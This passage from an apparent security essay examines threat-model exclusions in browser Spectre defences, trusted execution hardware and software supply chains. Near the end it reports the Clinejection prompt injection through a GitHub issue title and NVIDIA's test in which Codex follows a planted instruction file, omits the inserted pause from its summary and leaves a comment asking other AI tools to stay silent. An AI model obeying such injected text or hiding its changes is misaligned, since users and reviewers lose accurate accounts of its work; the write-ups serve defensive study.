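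Adam Shostack reviewed the document in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He praised it for discussing the limits of each defence and for showing what Google needed from the makers of compilers and platforms. He wanted diagrams and more links, because readers who do not design browsers would struggle to follow it. He also questioned treating a click or tap as evidence that a user wants to hand over a password, since people tap on things to find out what they do.

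Shostack chose the document because it applies beyond browsers. Chromium's warning covers any software that runs code from more than one source and tries to maintain a security boundary within one process. The office assistant writes small programs to handle attachments from strangers. If its makers ran those programs in the process that holds the employee's mail, the warning would apply. V8's *Untrusted code mitigations* similarly advises developers to consider defences if their product generates and runs code they do not fully control.

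The revised threat model has not been well maintained. The copy in Chromium's main code repository still contains a prediction, "As of May 2018", that Site Isolation would be ready for version 67 or 68. The premise has held up, but readers who want to know what Chrome isolates today must look elsewhere.

### Why the V8 team gave up on a software cure

Before Site Isolation shipped, the V8 team tried to fix the problem in software. Adding a speculation barrier at every branch, where the program chooses between two paths, made the Octane benchmark 2.8 times slower. Forcing array positions into range, even when the processor guessed wrong, caused a slowdown of only 10% but covered just one kind of check.

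A more thorough repair reserved one register as a flag. The program updates the flag by arithmetic, which involves no guess, so that it equals 1 on the correct path and 0 after a wrong guess. It then multiplies each memory address by the flag, so every read on a wrong path goes to address zero, which holds nothing secret. This slowed programs by 19%, and Mcilroy and colleagues sketched a proof that it works against the first variant of Spectre within their model. But in the second variant, an attacker can make the processor jump to a place in the code that never updates the flag. As with Paterson's proof about TLS, the mathematics was sound, but the attack fell outside the proof's conditions.

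The fourth variant ended the attempt to defend against Spectre in software. In this variant, the processor guesses that a read does not depend on an earlier write that is still in progress, so the read may return an old value. A software defense therefore can't rely on any value the program has just stored being read back correctly. Mcilroy and colleagues admit that this variant "defeats everything we could think of". Addressing just one part of the problem would have required redesigning the last stages of their compiler, and the browser contained millions of lines of other code.

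The repairs they did ship were fragile. An engineer working on V8 added an optimisation that accidentally removed some of them. The repairs add instructions that do nothing when the processor guesses correctly, so an optimising compiler can treat them as redundant.

V8's *A year with Spectre* (2019) calls the engineering effort spent on Spectre "disproportionate to its threat level", because ordinary bugs in V8 let attackers read memory faster and more directly, and some let them alter memory or take control of the process, which Spectre cannot do. This is a strong argument against trying to block every leak in the compiler, but not against Site Isolation, which also limits what an attacker gains from ordinary bugs.

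V8 now turns off its software mitigations for Spectre by default on platforms where the surrounding product is expected to use process isolation. The mitigations can slow heavy computation by up to 15%, so the default makes sense for Chrome, which uses process isolation. A developer who puts V8 into another product on the same platform without separating processes gets neither defence unless they read the documentation, which states the assumption, and turn the mitigations on.

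### Google's 2021 demonstration

In March 2021 Google's security team published a working attack in JavaScript so that website owners could judge the risk. Röttger and Janc (2021) report that it leaked 1 kilobyte per second from Chrome 88 on an Intel processor, and that it also worked on other processors, including Apple's M1, without major changes. A less stable version reached 8 kilobytes per second.

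The slowest version leaked 60 bytes per second using clocks with a precision of one millisecond or worse, enough to leak a 30-character login token in half a second. In 2019 the V8 team had reported just over 10 bytes per second from JavaScript with a coarse clock. The newer result supports the prediction in the 2018 threat model that blurring the clocks would not help for long.

Site Isolation and the related defences keep valuable data out of the memory that Spectre can reach, but Röttger and Janc stress that they do not prevent Spectre itself. Their success depends partly on website developers, who must tell browsers which pages and files to isolate. The Chromium team also asked developers to do this that month and called the attacks "quite practical today". TLS 1.3 similarly leaves application developers to handle message sizes.

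### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Chrome's exclusion depends on hardware and operating systems keeping processes apart, and researchers keep finding ways across that boundary and similar ones. In 2025 a team at ETH Zurich disclosed a new class of flaw in Intel processors. HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short* reports that it exposes kernel memory despite existing defences. That September, another ETH Zurich attack read data belonging to a server's administrator from inside a virtual machine. Root (2025) lists AMD's newest processors among those affected.

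In August 2026 two MIT researchers published a method called Interrupt Injection. Standard defences clear out an attacker's training before the kernel relies on the processor's predictions, but they leave a gap of a few nanoseconds in between. The researchers exploited that gap with interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current work to handle something else. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) reports that they read kernel memory with 92% accuracy from an unprivileged account, with all the modern defences against that variant switched on. Engineers had widely assumed that interrupts were harmless here, although Kocher and colleagues had listed interrupt handling as an open question in 2018, with a different attack in mind. *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026) reports that AMD is issuing a fix, while Intel chose to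 pay a bounty.

Branch Target Reuse followed in September. It targets compilers that translate a program while it runs, which exist in browsers and in the kernel (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). On Linux, it can leak the root password hash in minutes (Underhill, 2026, *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes*).

Spectre also affects newer chip families. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) covers tests of processors built on RISC-V, an open instruction set. All the major Spectre variants worked, and on one chip the researchers read kernel memory at 338 bytes per second. Software defences written for other architectures cannot be applied directly to RISC-V.

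Cloudflare kept the design that Chrome abandoned. Its Workers service runs small programs for many customers inside one process and relies on V8 to keep them apart. Cloudflare says a separate process for each customer would be uneconomic, because it would drastically reduce the number of customers it could serve. To compensate for the shared process, it freezes the clocks a program can see while the program computes, and moves programs that behave suspiciously into their own processes.

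An early attack on this service leaked 120 bits per hour. In August 2026 researchers reached 12 bits per second on the live service, 360 times as fast, by using a clock elsewhere on the network and avoiding the detector. *Remote Spectre Attack Leaks Cloudflare Worker JWT* (Jungco, 2026) reports that they controlled both the attacking and the victim program, and stole only a token they had planted themselves. Cloudflare has since blocked the technique and found no sign that anyone had used it. The service's design was defensible when leaking a short password would have taken half an hour or more, but it is much harder to defend at 12 bits per second.

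*SpecIBT*, a January 2026 paper on verified defences, attributes the stream of new attacks to "unclear attacker models", as well as to coding mistakes and poor trade-offs between security and speed. Another difficulty is deciding who should defend against these attacks. When researchers reported a new technique affecting all of AMD's Zen processors, AMD (2026) replied that its existing guidance to software developers still applied. That is a fair response to a technique that builds on a known flaw, but it leaves the work to thousands of developers.

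### How much harm Spectre has done

Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratories. More than eight years after the first paper, publicly confirmed cases of criminals or spies using Spectre are hard to find. Attackers need unusual expertise and usually have to run code on the victim's processor. Röttger and Janc thought even their published code would need significant changes before a criminal could use it. As the V8 team argued, anyone with that much skill can often find an ordinary bug that gives them more than Spectre would.

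The absence of known attacks is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Spectre only reads data, and the processor discards the work that does the reading, so an attack may leave little trace. Chrome also closed off much of the largest target within about six months. The remaining risk is probably small for a patched personal computer but larger on cloud servers, where an attacker can rent space on the same machine as a victim and has plenty of time to take measurements.

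## Trusted hardware that excludes side channels and physical access

A cloud customer normally has to trust whoever runs the server, because the server's operating system can read everything in memory. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell hardware meant to remove that need by providing a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the processor seals off from all other software, including the operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes this as separating who runs the chip (the cloud provider), who secures it (the chip maker) and who controls the data (the customer). By 2024 Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all promoting the technology for AI work, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

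### Sealed memory and attestation

Intel's older version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), isolates a selected part of one program, called an enclave. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer usually rents. In each case the processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, with keys that the operator's software cannot read. The provider's hypervisor, the program that shares one physical machine among many virtual ones, still controls when each virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, but cannot read or change the data inside.

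*Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* lists bugs in the provider's software, malicious insiders and crash dumps that happen to contain a customer's data among the threats that SEV-SNP addresses. The protection causes a slowdown of only 2% to 4% on the benchmarks the paper cites.

But a remote customer cannot see whether the provider has switched the protection on, so they check through attestation. Intel's developer guide for SGX describes a typical exchange. The customer's server sends a challenge containing a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old response. The processor produces a report that includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the code and data first loaded into the enclave. An enclave supplied by Intel signs the report with a key specific to that device. The customer checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the expected one, and only then sends any secrets.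 AMD's version works similarly, with a key unique to each chip and a certificate from AMD that the chip is genuine.

All of this depends on the signing key staying inside the hardware. Anyone who copied the key could sign a report for a program running on an unprotected computer.

### What Intel and AMD left out

In the notes for its SGX development kit, Intel states that SGX "is not designed to handle side channel attacks" and leaves the defence to developers who build enclaves. SEV-SNP likewise has no specific hardware protection against several kinds of side channel (AMD, 2020), and AMD expects programmers to write sensitive code, such as cryptographic libraries, so that it resists them. But OpenSSL's policy also excludes side channels on the same machine, so a developer who runs that library inside a TEE has no firm promise of protection from either the chip maker or OpenSSL, although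 each may still help in practice.

AMD also excludes attempts to work out which program a virtual machine is running, reasoning that the data is typically more sensitive than the code. That is sensible for a database but less obviously right for agents, since Zhang and colleagues could guess something about people's occupations from which agents those people used.

AMD says SEV-SNP can stop an attacker who removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere. It excludes integrity attacks on the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory, while the virtual machine is running. AMD said in January 2020 that such attacks "are very complex and require a significant level of local access and resources", so the exclusion is based on how difficult they were at that time.

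Intel's position is harder to follow because the SGX hardware changed but kept its name. The SGX development notes promise that tapping the memory will yield only encrypted data, and they promise protection against replay, in which an attacker puts back an old copy of that data. Later server chips dropped the tree of integrity checks that had provided the replay protection. Gramine, a project for running ordinary programs inside enclaves, explains that this allowed much larger enclaves and better performance, but that the hardware no longer prevented tampering on the memory bus.

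Intel (2026) now sets out the difference in a technical paper on memory protection, first issued in November 2025 and revised in April 2026. The paper lists confidentiality, integrity and replay protection against software attacks, but for physical attacks it lists only partial confidentiality, at best partial integrity, and no replay protection. This is a much better declaration than the old notes, but a customer who chose SGX because of those notes would have to know to look for it.

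### Foreshadow and other attacks from software

The best-known attack through the excluded side channels is Foreshadow, from 2018. It used speculative execution to read data in enclaves, including attestation keys, and required only software running on the machine. Van Bulck and colleagues write that it "completely erodes trust" in unpatched SGX machines.

Although Intel had excluded side channels, it responded to Foreshadow with processor updates and a procedure for renewing attestation keys, so that customers could tell repaired machines from unrepaired ones. It had little choice, because the exclusion depended on developers being able to protect their enclaves through careful programming, and no code inside an enclave could have stopped Foreshadow.

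AMD has held more firmly to its exclusion of ordinary side channels. *SNPeek* reports that when customers told AMD about a toolkit that measures these leaks on SEV-SNP, the company replied that every technique involved was already known, documented and out of scope. AMD also pointed to new features on its latest processors, including one that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

### A probe on the memory bus

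In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers attacked trusted hardware through its memory wiring. Each used an interposer, a small piece of hardware that fits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard.

Researchers at KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham developed Battering RAM, an attack that makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory, which breaks the separation the processor is meant to enforce. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD says an attacker with privileged control of the machine and physical access to its motherboard could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of a protected virtual machine.

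WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, observes memory traffic without altering it. On these chips, the same value stored at the same address under the same key always produces the same encrypted text. An observer who sees enough traffic can therefore build a dictionary that matches encrypted text to the original values. This works best when there are few possible values. Intel's earlier assurance that tapping the memory would give access only to encrypted data was still literally true, but an attacker could now work out some of the original values from that data.

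Both attacks applied to servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. In October the WireTap group extended its work to the current type, DDR5. The new attack, *TEE.fail*, affected Intel's recent server processors and the newest version of SEV-SNP. AMD's feature for hiding encrypted memory did not help, because it stops software from reading the encrypted text but does not stop a probe on the memory bus.

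Earlier researchers had estimated that equipment for this kind of attack cost about $170,000. Unmitigated Risk gives the cost of TEE.fail as $1,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says it costs the same as the group's earlier attack and takes about 15 minutes. The TEE.fail researchers extracted the attestation keys and used them to forge a TDX report with nonsense fingerprints, which Intel's checks accepted at the highest level of trust. They did this on test systems, not live services.

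SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also undermine the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors, which is more worrying for AI services. An attacker can run AI workloads with no TEE, and the customer's check would still pass.

### How the vendors replied

In its notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" on physical attacks of this type. AMD said it planned no mitigations for Battering RAM or TEE.fail, citing the table of threats in its 2020 white paper for both.

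That citation is fair for Battering RAM, because the table contains a row for manipulating the memory bus while a virtual machine is running. It fits TEE.fail poorly, because TEE.fail passively reads the bus of a running machine, while the table's two rows on physical attacks cover offline memory analysis and active memory corruption. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD treats the exclusion as covering physical attacks in general, which is broader than what the white paper says. AMD also did not revisit its original reason for the exclusion, which was that such attacks need local access and significant resources. A $1,000 attack may still need local access, but it does not need significant resources.

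A vendor can still address an attack that its threat model excludes. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD announced fixes, dated December 2025, for a different physical attack that also fell outside the threat model. AMD probably acted because an update could fix that flaw. By contrast, no update can change how Intel's existing chips encrypt memory, according to the Ethereum forum post, and the same is presumably true of AMD's.

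### When the operator is the attacker

In a rented data centre, the operator has physical access to the hardware and is also the party that the customer bought the TEE to guard against. Excluding physical attacks is therefore harder to accept there than for a computer in a locked office, where the owner controls access and the attacker is outside.

GTS3's *Limitations of traditional side-channel attacks* explains that someone who controls an ordinary server's operating system doesn't need side channels, because they can read the data directly. Researchers therefore usually assumed a weaker attacker who rents a neighbouring virtual machine and gets only noisy measurements. A TEE blocks direct access, so it also gives the operator a reason to use side channels, and an operator who controls the machine can get much cleaner measurements than a neighbour could. Intel and AMD thus excluded the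 two kinds of attack, physical access and side channels, that a hostile operator is best placed to try.

How much this matters depends on the operator. A large cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose. The Ethereum forum post is instead about networks that anyone can join by contributing a machine, where the operator may be an anonymous stranger who keeps the server at home. In those networks, attestation is the main reason to trust the machine.

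### The case for leaving locks to the operator

It is reasonable for Intel and AMD to exclude physical attacks, because a chip maker cannot control who enters a data center. A physical attack requires someone to open a particular server and fit a device, while one software flaw may expose thousands of machines to a remote attacker. Protection against software attacks is therefore worth having even if an attacker could reach the hardware.

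Stronger hardware would also involve trade-offs. Intel dropped its original integrity checks to make enclaves larger and faster. Some newer chips offer an optional replacement that stores a short check value in memory that would otherwise help correct errors, which improves integrity but makes the machine somewhat less reliable. Most customers would probably choose the faster machine.

The argument works less well for attestation keys. Tapping a server should compromise only that server, but an attacker can use a stolen key to forge attestations for computers they never touched. A customer could accept only chips that the cloud provider confirms are in its own buildings. That would make forgery harder, but the customer would again have to trust the provider.

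The other weakness in the vendors' case is how people describe the product. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* concludes that the technology ensures a provider "cannot purposefully or accidentally see or corrupt" customers' data. AMD's white paper, which the article cites, does not promise this against a provider willing to physically access the memory bus. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) says that companies large and small that use TEEs exaggerate the protection they offer. Chip makers document the exclusion, but cloud providers, and then the companies selling AI services, tend to omit it when they repeat the claim.

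### Agent designs on top of the same hardware

Systems built on a TEE inherit its exclusions, even if their designers don't restate them. *Montsalvat* (2023), a tool that splits Java programs between an enclave and the outside, assumes an attacker with access to the physical hardware and relies on SGX to defeat probes on the memory bus. That assumption about SGX was reasonable given Intel's early documents, but it is wrong on the later server chips, even if the tool's code is unchanged.

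Two agent architectures from 2026 are in a similar position. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes an operating system in which an agent declares its task and receives only the capabilities that the task requires. It assumes that isolation mechanisms such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV are "logically reliable" and does not mention physical attacks. The word "logically" may be meant to exclude them, but the paper doesn't explain it. The label "AMD SEV" is also imprecise. According to AMD's white paper, the versions before SEV-SNP assumed a hypervisor that might have bugs but was not malicious. Somebody could therefore build AgenticOS on one of those versions, satisfy the assumption as written, and have no protection designed for a malicious host.

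To limit other leaks, Zhao and colleagues propose padding outputs and batching requests so that a compromised agent cannot easily smuggle out data through size and timing. They also want the system's lowest layer to attest to each agent's starting state to support an audit trail. If that attestation relied on the kind of key TEE.fail extracted, an operator could produce convincing reports from a machine that was not running AgenticOS.

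*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit. Its design puts a checking layer between agents and their models, tools and stored data. The paper places physical attacks, side channels and compromise of the host operating system out of scope, assumes that nobody can extract the layer's private keys, and warns that breaking an assumption voids the guarantees that depend on it. These are ordinary conditions for a company that owns its servers, but on a rented server the host operating system belongs to the provider. A company that rents could put the whole system in a TEE, but it would then rely on Intel's or AMD's threat model, which also excludes physical attacks and side channels.

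### What a customer can conclude

Suppose the makers of the office assistant moved its model into a TEE and told customers that not even the cloud provider could read their mail. A customer who verified the attestation could reasonably believe that a remote administrator, an intruder in the provider's systems or another tenant would need a new hardware or firmware flaw to read the mail in memory. Such flaws do appear, and Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, in 2023, as the first software-only attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection. The attestation report includes firmware versions, so a customer can at least refuse a machine that lacks the latest fixes.

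The customer cannot rule out that a technician with access to the racks could read the mail. Since TEE.fail, a valid attestation also does not prove on its own that the model is running inside a TEE. On both points, the customer relies on the provider's locks, staff and contract, much as before. The customer could usefully ask who can open the servers, whether the provider checks them for added hardware, and how the assistant's makers deal with side channels, which the chip maker has left to them.

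Attestation also covers only what was loaded at the start. It can show that the expected assistant is running, but the assistant still reads incoming email, and an instruction hidden in an email works as well inside a TEE as outside it.

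## Software supply chains: signed updates, trusted maintainers and provenance

Even after a successful attestation, someone has to decide whether the program should run, and almost nobody reads all the code they depend on. In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker reaches victims through software or components the victims already trust.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust", why reading source code is not enough to show that a program can be trusted. A compiler is a program that translates source code into instructions for the processor. Thompson showed how to alter a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it translates the Unix login program. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will find the alteration. Thompson therefore added a second alteration, which makes the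 compiler insert both alterations whenever it translates its own source. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the original source. From then on, compiling the clean source with the tainted compiler produces another tainted compiler.

Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code they did not write. David A. Wheeler later showed that users can rebuild a compiler, starting from an unrelated one, and compare the results. The comparison reveals tampering unless both compilers were altered in the same way. Few people do this, and most instead check a signature or rely on a maintainer's reputation. Some now check a signed record of how the software was built.

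### SolarWinds and the signed update

A software company signs its updates with a private key, and the customer's computer rejects any file that does not match the signature. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since the company signed it. The check cannot detect tampering before that point, so the customer also relies on the company's build system, the machines that turn source code into a finished product.

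The American company SolarWinds sold a network-management product called Orion. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, were in the company's network by September 2019. They put a program on the build system that waited for Orion to compile, swapped in an altered source file, and then restored the original. SolarWinds' developers could have studied their source code and found nothing wrong, much as in Thompson's lecture, although the attackers did not alter the compiler. The company signed the altered product and distributed it from March to June 2020.

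SolarWinds told the US securities regulator that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The backdoor stayed dormant for up to two weeks before contacting the attackers, who chose a few victims to pursue. In February 2021 the White House said these included nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1% of the recipients. Pursuing so few victims probably helped keep the operation secret until December 2020, when the security company FireEye traced a breach of its own network to an Orion update.

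Customers who had put off updating were safer than those who had followed the usual advice to update promptly. The signature was still useful because it forced attackers to get inside SolarWinds, when they could otherwise have tampered with the update anywhere between SolarWinds and the customer.

### XZ Utils and the honest maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of open-source compression tools found in nearly every version of Linux. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful fixes. During 2022 other accounts, which now look invented, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and by 2023 was publishing releases.

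In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, part of XZ Utils loads into the program that lets administrators log in remotely over SSH, and the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on those systems. Jia Tan had hidden the code in files that passed for test data. The script that activated it was in the downloadable release but not in the public source repository. *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry of Python software, advises projects to refuse binary and other opaque files from contributors because such files can hide malicious code.

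Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that SSH logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the release. By then the backdoor had reached test editions of several Linux systems but almost none of the stable ones. Its discovery depended largely on Freund's curiosity about the delay. The open-source process had no step that would have tested Jia Tan's intentions, and access controls do not help against someone the project has authorised to publish.

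Dishonest maintainers still seem to account for a minority of compromises. Filippo Valsorda surveyed 18 open-source compromises from 2024 and 2025. According to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison, three followed a handover of control to somebody untrustworthy, five began with phishing, about five with stolen long-lived credentials, and four with automated jobs that outsiders could trigger.

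Attackers also deceive honest maintainers. In March 2026, attackers targeted a maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript package with 101 million weekly downloads, and published versions that installed malware. In September, the security team for the Rust programming language warned of a campaign in which attackers invite maintainers to a video call about a job or contract and then persuade them to install something.

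### What provenance leaves out

Provenance is a signed record of where a package came from and how it was built. The best-known scheme is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a set of guidelines agreed across the industry. At level 2 of its build track, a hosted service builds the package and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds so that they cannot interfere with one another or access the signing key.

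The specification's section on what it does not cover states that "SLSA does not address organizations that intentionally produce malicious software", although it can reduce the risk from insiders at an organisation the user trusts. SLSA also does not show whether programmers followed secure coding practices. A package's SLSA level implies nothing about its dependencies, the other packages it needs to run, which users must judge separately. These are good exclusions to declare because none of these matters could be settled from a build record. A perfect build record for XZ Utils would have correctly shown that the release came from one of its maintainers.

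A package with valid provenance can still be malicious, though users may take "valid provenance" to mean that it is safe. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python project. They tampered with its cache on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, where the cache stores files that later jobs reuse to save time. PyPI reports that the first malicious releases came through the project's genuine release process and had valid attestations, which would have reassured anyone who checked them before installing. Those attestations later helped investigators narrow their search to the source code and the build. A second batch of malicious releases, published with an old access token, had no attestations and was easy to spot.

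A larger case followed on 11 May 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries on npm, the main JavaScript registry. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

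SLSA (2026) explains how the attackers obtained valid provenance for all 84 versions. They proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated job ran it with the main project's privileges. The attackers' code put altered files in the shared cache, and the release job later loaded them. The malicious code then read the release job's short-lived identity credential from memory and used it to publish. The attestations accurately named TanStack's repository, its release job and the usual builder, so a customer who checked all three would have accepted the malware.

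Several reports said the packages had level 3 attestations. The SLSA project disputes this, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2 and a level 3 service would have prevented the cache tampering. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but it is right on this point, since level 3 explicitly forbids one build from planting false entries in another's cache. The project also concedes that no SLSA level covers the unsafe job setting that let the attackers in. Developers on GitHub currently reach level 3 by using a shared release procedure, so they must trust whoever controls it.

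Other checks might have helped. Both jobs that published malware ended with a "failed" status because TanStack's own tests had found a problem. An alert for packages published by failed jobs could have shortened the exposure by hours, but the standard tools for verifying SLSA records do not check job status. Independent rebuilding, which resembles Wheeler's answer to Thompson, would have shown that the published packages did not match their source. Google's rebuilding project covered about 9,500 packages in July 2025, by Willison's count, while PyPI alone receives 700 to 800 new projects a day.

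### Cline and the agent that read issues

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025 its developers added a second agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the problem reports ("issues") that users file on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the second agent could run commands on its host machine.

In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) found that instructions in an issue's title could make the Cline project's AI agent run an attacker's code. In his tests on a copy of the project, the agent complied every time. Cline had limited the agent's permissions so that it could read the source code but not change it. But the agent's job shared a cache with the job that published nightly test versions, which held Cline's release credentials. An attacker could therefore start with an issue title, use the shared cache to reach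 those credentials, and publish a release.

Cline later told Khan that production releases had needed a maintainer's approval. But the nightly credentials could also publish production versions, so an attacker who had them could bypass the release procedure and its approval check. GitHub had also changed its rules for clearing old cache entries in November 2025, which made this kind of cache tampering much faster and weakened Cline's defences without any change to Cline.

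Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, tried several other channels over the next five weeks without a useful answer, and published on 9 February. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company removed the agent within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Its staff checked a management page that did not list the exposed token and showed no active tokens.

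On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they held working Cline credentials, and Khan passed this on. Cline replied that it had replaced everything. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used a token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records a single change, an instruction to install OpenClaw, which is a separate AI agent. Attackers have also published malicious add-ons for OpenClaw. The version was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity estimated that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

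Cline called the change benign, and OpenClaw is legitimate software, but it is an agent that can act on a person's computer, and these developers had not asked for it. Cline had recently celebrated five million installations, and an attacker with the same token could instead have published a program that stole passwords.

The attacker most likely got in through the issue-sorting agent, since it was open to everyone and the later steps fit. Many accounts treat this as proven, but the evidence is a little weaker than that. Khan found signs of cache tampering in Cline's nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February and calls the agent "the most obvious path", but says the first step is unclear. Cline's account describes what an attacker could have done through the agent but does not trace what this attacker did.

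Other coding agents shared Cline's weakness. In August 2026, researchers reported critical flaws in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that an attacker could exploit with one malicious GitHub issue, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026). All three companies released mitigations.

### LiteLLM and the security scanner

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Both contained code to collect cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and send them to a domain that did not belong to the LiteLLM project.

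*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's leaders Dholakia and Jaff (2026), traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. LiteLLM had not pinned the scanner to an exact version, so it ran a compromised one. The scanner shared an environment with the release process, where every step, including the scan, had access to long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Nobody seems to have declared the assumption that the scanner could be trusted with this access. Afterwards the company set up a working group whose tasks include building threat models.

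LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that people may have received the malware through another package that depends on LiteLLM, such as an agent framework or an MCP server. Willison reports that 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM and that 88% of them had no version limits that would have excluded the malicious releases. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image pinned its dependencies.

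Published figures for the exposure differ. LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes. Willison cites an analysis of PyPI's public data that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads and 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The two counts imply roughly similar rates, about 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute, so the sources differ mainly on how long the packages were available. PyPI's figure is the better one because PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. Neither download count measures the number of victims, because automated systems often download the same package many times.

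As with XZ Utils, people noticed the attack because a machine misbehaved. According to the security company Trend Micro, a bug in the malware made it start copies of itself endlessly until the computer crashed. Callum McMahon, who reported the attack to PyPI, used Claude to confirm that the package was malicious. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the project owner's account closed the public issue about the attack as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded it with comments. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the account.

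Cline and LiteLLM both responded by moving towards short-lived credentials, so that a stolen token would soon stop working. This helps, but the TanStack attackers stole a short-lived credential in May and used it immediately. Short-lived credentials are effective only if untrusted code cannot run alongside them. LiteLLM began separating its tests, scans and releases, and Cline removed the shared cache from its publishing jobs. PyPI had advised against shared caches in release processes in December 2024, after the Ultralytics attack. That was a year before Cline added its agent and 17 months before the TanStack attack.

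### Waiting a few days

PyPI now recommends a "dependency cooldown", which makes the installer ignore packages published recently, for example in the last three days. A cooldown of that length would have protected developers from the malicious versions of both Cline and LiteLLM. It would have done little against the XZ Utils backdoor, which went unnoticed for five weeks, or the SolarWinds attack, in which customers had the altered update for months.

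A cooldown delays every new release, including urgent security fixes, so PyPI suggests pairing it with a tool that lets those fixes through. The defence also assumes that somebody else will find the malware during the wait. This is reasonable for a popular package, because security companies scan new releases automatically, but a little-used connector for an AI agent may not get the same scrutiny.

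PyPI closed a related gap before any known attack had used it. In July 2026 it began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, to stop an attacker with a stolen token from adding malware to an old version that people considered stable. PyPI's developers said there was no technical reason this attack had not already happened, and attackers had apparently not realised it was possible.

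### When a compromised dependency already means defeat

Agent developers sometimes treat harm from a malicious dependency as out of scope. The argument resembles Chromium's for excluding attackers who can run software as the user. A dependency is code that the developer has chosen to run, so its author can already do harm, and another way to do it is not a new vulnerability.

OpenAI took this position on Codex, its coding agent. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in April 2026, describes a test in which NVIDIA's security testers wrote a malicious library and used it in a small program. When the library detected that it was running inside Codex, it wrote a project instruction file of the kind coding agents trust. The testers then asked Codex to change a greeting. Codex followed the planted file instead, adding a five-minute pause to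 the program and leaving the greeting unchanged. It left the pause out of its summary and added a comment asking other AI tools not to mention it either.

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked how much risk the attack added to that of an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether a reviewer could see the change. On 19 August it concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk already posed by compromised dependencies and existing model APIs, the services through which programs call a language model. It planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment" because the attacker already has code running, but says that agents add a new dimension to the risk.

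OpenAI's answer is convincing for the program in NVIDIA's test. The program called the malicious library every time it ran, so the library could have paused for five minutes without Codex's help. Anyone who read the changed lines would also have seen the pause and the strange comment. An agent adds no harm when a malicious dependency could have produced the same result alone, with the same chance of escaping notice.

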